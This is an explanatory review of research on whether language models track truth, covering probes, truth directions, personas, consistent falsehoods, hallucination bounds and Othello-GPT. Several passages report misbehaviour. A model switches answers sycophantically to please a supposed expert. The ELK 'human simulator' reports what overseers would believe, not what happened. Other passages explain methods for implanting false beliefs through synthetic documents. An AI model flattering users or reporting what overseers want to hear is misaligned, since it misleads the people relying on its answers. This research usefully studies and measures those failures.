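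They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles where annotators had labelled every mention of an event. Of the 71,274 mentions that the annotators were certain about, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time (2.09% × 2.09%). The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

The labels weaken this evidence that false claims cluster. They follow FactBank, an annotation scheme that records whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign therefore contains an event labeled "false". The count shows only that articles differ in how many events they deny.

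To calculate how much clustering would help prediction, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a world in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer. One text might be "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both answers are correct in a fraction ρ of the texts, and both are picked at random from the possible answers in the rest.

The cost of a prediction, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average cost. Suppose half of the texts are true, there are A possible answers, and A is so large that a random answer is almost never correct. A network that has memorised the correct answers but ignores the first half of the text has to split its bet on the last token. It gives probability ½ to the correct answer and spreads the other ½ over the whole list.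 A network that checks the first answer knows which kind of text it is in. The costs, in bits, are:

| | True text | False text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first answer | 1 | 1 + log₂ A | 1 + ½ log₂ A |
| Checks the first answer | 0 | log₂ A | ½ log₂ A |

Checking saves exactly 1 bit per text. For any other share ρ of true texts, the saving is the *binary entropy*

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

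If 99% of the texts are true, the saving is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. If all of them are true, the saving is zero.

In this world the first answer shows whether the second is random. In real text, one statement reveals much less about another. At the rates in the news corpus, learning whether one event is "false" saves only about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another event from the same article is. The real saving is presumably larger, because a language model usually has many earlier statements to use and the web varies in reliability far more than professional news does. The hypothesis depends on how much larger the saving is, which is unknown.

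### How a single layer can do it

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a very small network on these texts to see how it would separate true from false. Its single layer averages the contributions of the tokens so far and adds that average to each token's activations. A normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length. In the activations, each token has its own input entry and an output entry that raises the probability of that token coming next.

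After training, subjects and answers contribute in opposite ways. The real strengths vary, but if all of them are set to 1, the contributions look like this:

| Entry | "France's capital" adds | "Paris" adds | "Rome" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, "France's capital" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Input, "Italy's capital" | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Output, "Paris" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Output, "Rome" | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the text gives Paris as France's capital, the contributions cancel completely, but if it gives Rome, all four entries remain. The activation vector is therefore longer for a false text than for a true one.

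Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference along one direction. At the answer, the activations also contain a 1 that marks the token and a 1 that marks its position. In a true text these are the only nonzero entries, so the squared length is 2. In a false text the four leftover entries, halved because the layer averages over two tokens, add 4 × ¼, so the squared length is 3. Dividing by the length makes the position entry 1/√2, or 0.71, in true texts and 1/√3, or 0.58, in false ones. A probe can therefore separate true texts from false ones using this entry alone.

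Before the rescaling, no linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones, because each activation is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the answer. Swapping the answers in the two correct statements about France and Italy gives two false ones. Together, the two true statements contain the same parts as the two false ones, so a linear probe's scores add up to the same total for each pair. The probe therefore cannot score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

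The same rescaling improves the prediction. When the network then predicts Churchill's nationality in a true text, the entry for the memorised answer, "British", has little competition, and normalisation enlarges it. In a false text, the leftover entry for "Paris" is just as large, so the network favours neither answer strongly.

### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained every part of a network, using 512 subjects, 512 answers and 99% true texts. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of text, and then predicted them with near certainty even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a probe suddenly became able to separate true from false. At about the same time, the network's confidence on false texts fell. Separation emerged later when 99.9% of the texts were true and did not emerge when all of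 them were, as one would expect if the false texts provide the reward. Small networks trained on English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same phases.

The results are less clear in a language model trained on ordinary text. Pythia-6.9B is useful here because its developers published copies saved throughout its training. The table shows how often the model completed a factual statement correctly, and how well a probe could separate true from false statements among those that came before it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

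| Training step | Correct completions | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the separation between true and false statements improves gradually while the model is still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this happens because new facts keep appearing during training. They found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up over many layers. Their small network therefore shows that prediction can produce a truth direction, but large models probably develop theirs in one or more other ways.

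### What "true" means to the network

The hypothesis also predicts that, whatever the mechanism, false statements in a prompt should make a language model less likely to answer correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. That would reduce a 90% probability to about 20%.

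They then subtracted the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones, multiplied the difference by three and added it to the activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. So the model's answers depend on something that lies along this direction.

The direction marks agreement with most of the training text, so it tracks truth only where most of that text is accurate. In the invented world, the "true" answer is by definition the one that appears most often with its subject in training. If most texts gave Milan as the capital of Italy, the direction would mark "Milan" as true and "Rome" as false. Common misconceptions and falsehoods that are consistent with one another are a harder test.

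This partly supports the language-sufficiency position. The small network needs only a store of associations and a way to compare them with the text, and nothing in it resembles a map of France. But it also infers whether the source is reliable, which the text does not state. The method also works only for statements whose answers are already stored, which excludes most of the questions that supporters of the world-model position think require an internal model.

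### Reliable and unreliable kinds of writer

An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), also proposes that networks distinguish between sources, but by how the sources write. It suggests that truthful sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, which together make up a truthful *persona*. In this account, the network infers from the prompt which persona is writing and continues in the same way.

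Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early chatbot, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular wrong answers. A probe on Alpaca's activations at the end of a question, before the chatbot had produced any answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing. This favours the persona account, because there was not yet an answer to compare with memory. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, which a network could check against memory, and they accept that the probe may be picking this up.

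They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, although the training and test questions were about unrelated facts. Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality, for example, can't teach a model that one cold day is weak evidence about the climate. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions did not raise it. The obvious explanation is that Alpaca already had many of the right answers and learned which kind of writer to imitate, though it may partly have learned a pattern in the test, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

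Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on equations that each began with the name of a source, so that they could control its training data. Every operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one version, some sources were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong. The researchers then trained the network on new sources' use of three operators and tested it on their use of a fourth. The network predicted that a source would be right about the fourth operator if it had been right about the other three, and wrong if it had been wrong about them.

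In another version, each source was right about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group to recognise. The network had still seen correct equations for every operator, but its predictions no longer followed a clear pattern. For the most truthful new source, it even gave incorrect answers a higher probability than correct ones, because the most similar source in its training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

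Probes also showed that, in the version with a truthful group, the network computed both answers whichever source it was imitating. They decoded the correct answer at least 92% of the time and the incorrect one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. If chatbots work this way, further training only needs to change which answer they give, which would explain why a modest number of examples had such a large effect on Alpaca.

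The two accounts overlap, and Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs partly as a way to quantify the persona hypothesis. The accounts differ on whether style is necessary. The sentences in Marks and Tegmark's experiment all have the same style, whether they place Paris in France or in Germany, so style alone can't explain why a probe separates the true ones from the false ones, but a comparison with memorised facts can. Style may still matter a lot in ordinary text, where it is often the quickest clue to how reliable a source is.

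### The trouble with "not"

A system that compares subjects with answers will make mistakes when a sentence contains the word "not". "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, even though Paris and Australia don't match. Levinstein and Herrmann found such failures in probes they trained on LLaMA 30b, an earlier Meta model. The training statements, collected by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, covered animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not in the training data, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

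Burns's method did no better. On simple statements and their negations, it was 50 to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave statements without "not" an average score of at least 0.97 and statements with it an average below 0.04. These scores satisfy both terms of the training formula almost perfectly, but they don't depend on whether the statements are true.

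More examples with "not" would probably fix this particular problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a deeper one. To train a probe with labels, researchers have to use statements that nobody disputes. Among those, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe could have found any of these. Burns's consistency test can't rule them out either, because for any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is always 1.

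### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) responded to these failures in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* by setting out four conditions that a state inside a language model must meet to count as something like a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things the model ought to know from its training.
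- *Coherence*: it respects logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true.
- *Uniformity*: one way of reading it works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy and Burns's group on a form of coherence, and neither was enough alone. Coherence has the advantage that we can test it without knowing the right answers. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not mark it as both even and odd.

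Interventions test the use condition, and Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper illustrates why it matters. Someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong can forecast stocks very well by predicting the opposite of what he says. But those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he keeps buying the stocks he recommends. Likewise, a probe's correct answers may not be the model's beliefs.

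Measuring how strongly a model believes something is harder still. Millière and Buckner summarise an argument by Keeling and Street that every current method is unreliable. A model's stated confidence varies because it generates text partly at random, and agreement among repeated answers depends on settings the user controls. The probability a model assigns to a string of tokens is also not its confidence in a claim, since the same claim can be worded in many ways.

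### Do newer probes generalise?

Probes may have failed on negated statements because the language models were too weak. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that generalisation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this by training probes on plain statements and applying them to negated ones, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the 2025 study found truth directions generalised well to simple logical variations, but less well to harder question sets such as TriviaQA.

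Poulis and colleagues show that the layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it got almost every negated statement backwards, scoring close to 0 where chance is 0.5. By the middle layers it handled both kinds well. This pattern would be expected if the early layers only compared Paris with France and later layers took "not" into account. But depth can't fully explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported, because they had probed some of the last layers of LLaMA 30b.

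Truth directions remain much weaker when a statement's truth has to be worked out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Judging these requires the same knowledge as before, plus counting. A probe trained on such lists scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities, which require no real counting, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models themselves could judge these statements correctly, and their largest model had about nine billion weights. Still, the results fit the idea that the most dependable truth directions come from comparing statements with stored facts.

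The wording of the prompt also changes the truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann had suggested that asking a model to think hard about a statement might make its representation of truth easier to find, and a similar prompt does help. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, and transfer from arithmetic to geography improved. A probe trained on two-operation equations then scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities. Another study cited by Poulis and colleagues, by Schouten and colleagues in 2025, found that a premise in the prompt can change whether a probe classifies the next statement as true. Tracking truth in context would require changes of this kind, provided they are correct.

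Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. This result is impressive because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in a very different way from "A triangle has three sides".

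The same probes failed almost completely on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, the probes barely detected a problem, scoring about 0.55. The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot seems to be part of the cause. Probes for the other kinds of truth, excluding ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before that training and 0.62 after it.

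A probe trained on all the material at once worked on all of it, so a general truth direction exists even though training on one kind of statement may not find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single subject. Steering the model along the narrow directions raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The general direction therefore meets Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition but apparently not their use condition, while the narrow ones meet use but not uniformity. This is compatible with the successful steering of Llama-3-8B, which used a direction taken from sentences about a single subject, the languages people speak.

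## When false statements are common or consistent

Truth directions and truthful personas explain how predicting text can favour truth when most of the text is accurate. Neither covers text in which a falsehood is as common as the truth, or in which the false statements are all consistent with one another.

Bertrand Russell raised this problem in 1907 as an objection to the *coherence theory of truth*, according to which a statement is true if it belongs to a large, consistent system of statements. He objected that false statements can belong to such a system too. The English bishop William Stubbs died in bed, but someone could write a consistent history in which Stubbs was hanged for murder, with court records and newspaper reports to match. Coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the real history to the invented one.

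A network trained only on text is like a reader who has both histories and nothing else to check them against. Researchers can test this objection by training a network on a true system and a consistent false one, in equal amounts, and measuring which one its predictions fit better.

### Mathematics problems with two answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran this experiment with 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contain random errors, so the wrong solution to this problem might end in 2x + 11. In another version, they all follow a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5. Krestnikov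 trained networks from scratch on each version.

The usual test is to check whether a network gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. This is misleading when there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, and a network can work out the correct solution but otherwise only copies frequencies. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct solution wins every comparison with a single error, although the network gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight overall. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible errors:

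share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error₁) + … + P(error₁₂)).

For the network that copies frequencies, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, which correctly shows no preference. The table compares the two measures.

| Weights | Random errors: correct solution wins the comparison | Random errors: share | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
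| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the network with 86 million weights favoured correct solutions over random errors, and by much less than the comparisons suggest. Its share was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second set of problems. The smaller networks' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors, because small networks spread some probability over solutions that never occur in their training text. Even after training on error-free text, a network with 3.5 million weights scored only 64.1% on a similar measure.

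No network favoured the correct solution over the consistent false rule. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Frequency mattered most when the errors were consistent. The networks gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. In one test with random errors, each correct solution came with four different wrong ones, so copying frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%. The network with 86 million weights gave it 36%.

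### Why some errors survive

Krestnikov first explained these results in terms of compression. A network that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and one false rule takes up much less space than thousands of unrelated errors. If networks favour the system of answers with the shortest description, they should favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated.

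Krestnikov tested this claim in two ways and withdrew it when neither test supported it. In the first, the wrong solutions followed several false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's success in comparisons from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov treated as strong support in an earlier version of the paper. But the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% with one rule to 47.8% with two, because the networks had only divided the same probability among more errors. In the second test, Krestnikov made a single false rule more complicated by having it draw on a longer table of constants, and the correct solution's share did not rise.

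Making the errors predictable lowered the correct answer's share. In this test, the false answer to a multiplication was off by one of ten fixed amounts, depending on the last digit of one of the numbers. For example, if the amount for the digit 4 is +7, the false answer to 34 × 12 is 415 instead of 408. Networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights partly learned this pattern, and the correct answer's share on new problems was 43 to 45%, compared with 54 to 57% when the errors were random.

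That may mean only that the networks became less sure of the correct answer, not that they came to favour the false one. When the correct answer was compared directly with the error that the pattern picks out, a network with 474 million weights still gave the correct answer about 65% of the probability.

One consistent false rule did fare worse than the correct rule, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. The false rule added a fixed amount to the first product in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% in the network with 86 million weights and higher in smaller networks. The false step may fit badly with the correct steps around it, but Krestnikov did not test this.

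Krestnikov also tried the experiment on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, with half of the training text original and half altered. When names were replaced consistently, for example "France" always with "Japan" and "Paris" always with "Tokyo", the networks favoured the original paragraph in only 46 to 49% of comparisons. This is a weak test of truth because consistent replacement turns "Paris is the capital of France" into another true sentence. When each name was replaced at random, the networks favoured the original about 70% of the time, but a network that only copies frequencies would have favoured it nearly every time, so that figure shows no preference for truth.

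These networks are small and their training text is narrow. The largest has 3.08 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Within those limits, Russell's objection holds up well, because training most of these networks to predict text did not lead them to favour the truth over a consistent falsehood that was equally common.

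### Misconceptions in large models

Popular misconceptions resemble Krestnikov's consistent errors, because the people who hold them make the same mistake. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions to test whether language models repeat such mistakes. Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a false answer. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, about a tenth of the right answer, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. But a model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may have learned its training text very well. The paper calls this kind of error an *imitative falsehood*.

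Better prediction should reduce errors like the one in multiplication and increase imitative falsehoods. The results fitted this, as larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest gave the superstition. The largest GPT-3 was still the best model, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Many of its truthful answers were evasive, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

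Lin and colleagues discarded some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score by design. But larger models did better than smaller ones on questions with the same wording that involved no misconception, so the wording probably did not cause the larger models' errors.

Later models do not follow this trend. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025), by the test's creators, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, performed close to the human level. It also reports that larger models now seem to do better even before they are trained to be chatbots, and that this training improves their results a lot. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) similarly finds that small models without further training tend to be less truthful the better they reason, but that above a certain size, reasoning and truthfulness improve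 together.

However, a high score on this test is weak evidence of truthfulness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation was the most useful feature, since the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

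Misconceptions that are corrected less often in print may persist longer. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), researchers gave people and chatbots the same 28 statements about autism. Overall, the chatbots endorsed myths more often than people did. They did better than people on myths that scientists have widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on several about social and emotional life, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy. This pattern would be expected if the models relied on corrections in text, though the study did not examine their training data.

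### What people would say and what is so

"Seven years of bad luck" is a false answer to the question of what happens if you break a mirror, but a good prediction of what many people would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why training may fail to separate true answers from predictions of what people would say. In their example, an AI system that guards a diamond predicts what a camera will show after various actions, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow take the tampering into account.

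The obvious remedy is to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the system's internal state and answers questions. People train it on simple scenes in which they can see what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training:

- A *direct translator* reads from the internal state where the diamond is and puts that into words.
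- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera so well that nobody could tell. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people labelling the training scenes are always right, the two reporters have equal training error, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator has lower training error because it reproduces the mistake.

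This difficulty is greater for language models. Their training text consists mostly of what people say, including their mistakes, so training a model to predict it rewards the human simulator's strategy directly. Further training on human ratings doesn't remove the difficulty, because the two strategies give different answers only where people are wrong, and there they can't supply the right labels.

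A network can correctly state a fact that most people get wrong only if it has information about that fact besides the common opinion. Text can supply this information, because experts write too, so it need not come from the internal model that supporters of the world-model position would expect. For example, the small network that Joshi and colleagues trained on equations computed the correct answer even when it was imitating a source that got it wrong. If every text makes the same mistake, and nothing else in the text conflicts with it, a text-only model has no information with which to correct it.

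### Facts that appear only once

Language models would make false statements even if everything in their training text were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They prove a lower limit on how often such plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*, occur when facts follow no pattern.

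The limit depends on facts that appear exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a large collection of text belong to people whose birthday appears there only once. About 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would then belong to people whose birthday the collection never mentions, according to an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. A network trained on the collection can only guess these dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

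The theorem covers N training examples, in which a fraction s of the examples are facts that appear only once. If each question has at least E possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the network's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. Training to predict text pushes δ towards zero. With 100 million mentions of birthdays, s = 0.20 and E = 364, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is negligible. With one million mentions the limit falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no limit.

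This result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not account for questions or the answer "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier limit is also uninformative if the collection of text is too large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

The new limit applies only to networks that have been trained on text but not trained further. A network can avoid it by answering "I don't know" more often than its training text does, which increases δ. Chatbots could learn to do this in further training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. They propose telling the model that it will lose points for a wrong answer. If a right answer gains one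 point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

These errors don't count against either position. A birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person, so an internal model of the world could not supply a missing one. But a system could estimate a small town's latitude from the latitudes of nearby towns. The theorem deliberately leaves out cases like this, where one fact helps to predict another.

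### Whether wide knowledge exposes a falsehood

The usual reply to Russell's objection is that a fiction may be internally consistent and still conflict with everything else we know. A false history of Bishop Stubbs would have to agree with thousands of documents about other people. Similarly, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c can be applied consistently but conflicts with the rest of arithmetic. It gives 11 for 3 × (2 + 5), whereas adding first gives 3 × 7 = 21. Krestnikov's networks were trained on little besides the problems themselves, so their training data revealed few such conflicts. When Krestnikov added chained verification to the solutions, the networks did better against consistent errors in pairwise comparisons, but the share was not measured in that variant.

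Large language models have broad knowledge, so researchers can test the reply by training them on falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they had another model invent a detailed world in which the fact was true and write 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

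The false facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival league. Others were technical claims that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

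Slocum and colleagues tested whether models did more than repeat false facts implanted through training. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told models that their training had included something false, or had another model argue against the implanted fact over several turns. Most of the implanted facts affected the models' answers to indirect questions and survived these challenges. A false fact given only in the prompt also affected indirect answers, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

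The blatant falsehoods were much less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated the law. Probes gave a similar result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to find any direction that separated the false ones from true statements. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. Some of their success may have come from the style of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

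So falsehoods that conflict with more of what a model has learned are harder to implant, as the reply predicts. But frequency could explain this too. The original training text must state the correct law of gravity far more often than it mentions one golfer's decision. The experiment doesn't show whether the false law is harder to implant because it conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits or because more sentences state the correct law.

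Two other results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the reply. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting worked as well or better in larger models, which know more and so should be harder to mislead. Larger models may simply learn more from the documents. They also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, check its answers for contradictions, using up to 1,200 tokens, and it seldom changed them. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

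Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever false fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of invented facts, and each document followed a statement of the fact it assumed. They then tested the model on false facts that were not in its training. They counted it as believing a fact if it acted on the fact without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, it held on to the facts less firmly than models trained on documents about a single fact. It did worst on blatant falsehoods and on invented events dated after its original training data ended. Prior knowledge could explain its difficulty with blatant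 falsehoods but not with the later events, because the model had learned nothing that could contradict those events.

They also read the activations with a method that translates them into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than usual. This is good evidence that wide knowledge lets a model detect a conflict, at least at first. After training on documents about one false fact, a model no longer reacted this way to that fact, but still did to other false facts. Models trained this way also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

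## Internal states that follow a game, a program or a journey

The record of a board game lists the moves but not where the pieces stand after each one. A reader has to work out each position by applying the latest move to the previous position. A language model that predicts only legal moves may have to do something similar. This makes games a clean test of truth-tracking in context, because the position changes with every token, the record never describes it in full, and researchers always know the right answer.

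### A board that never appears in the text

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game of Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black, but the record of the game lists only the move "C5". White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6, and C6 is legal only because D5 has changed colour.

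Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares are next to each other. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on tournament games from a set of about 140,000. The copy trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of positions, and the tournament copy did so in 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memory of whole games can't explain the improvement. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening from the training data, the error rate on games the network had not seen was still only 0.02%.

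They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong about more than 20% of squares, but a small two-layer network was wrong about only 1.7%. On an untrained Othello-GPT, the two-layer probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares, so its accuracy on the trained model did not come from the probe alone.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probe failed because it had been trained to read each disc's colour, whereas Othello-GPT encodes whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. If a number in the activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. A linear probe has to give that number the same weight on every turn,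 so it can't recover the colour. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, it classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the probe trained on colours.

### What flipping a disc adds

A reader of *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* objected to this kind of evidence because the moves determine the board, so a network that captures the statistics of the moves should have activations that correlate with the board anyway. An intervention can test whether the network also uses the board to choose its moves. For example, someone could change the activations after the opening move C5 so that the probe reads D5 as white again. If the network relies on what the probe reads, its predictions should drop C6 and add B5, D3 and F5, which become legal on the altered board. No legal game leads to this board, because the opening move C5 always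 captures D5, so the network can't have learned the right replies from games that reached that position.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that can be reached in legal play and 1,000 that can't. On each board, they adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones, whereas it would have been 2.68 and 2.59 if the network's predictions hadn't changed.

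Changing one layer was not enough, because the next layers partly restored the true board, presumably from the moves, which were still in the input. Changing five layers in a row worked best. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

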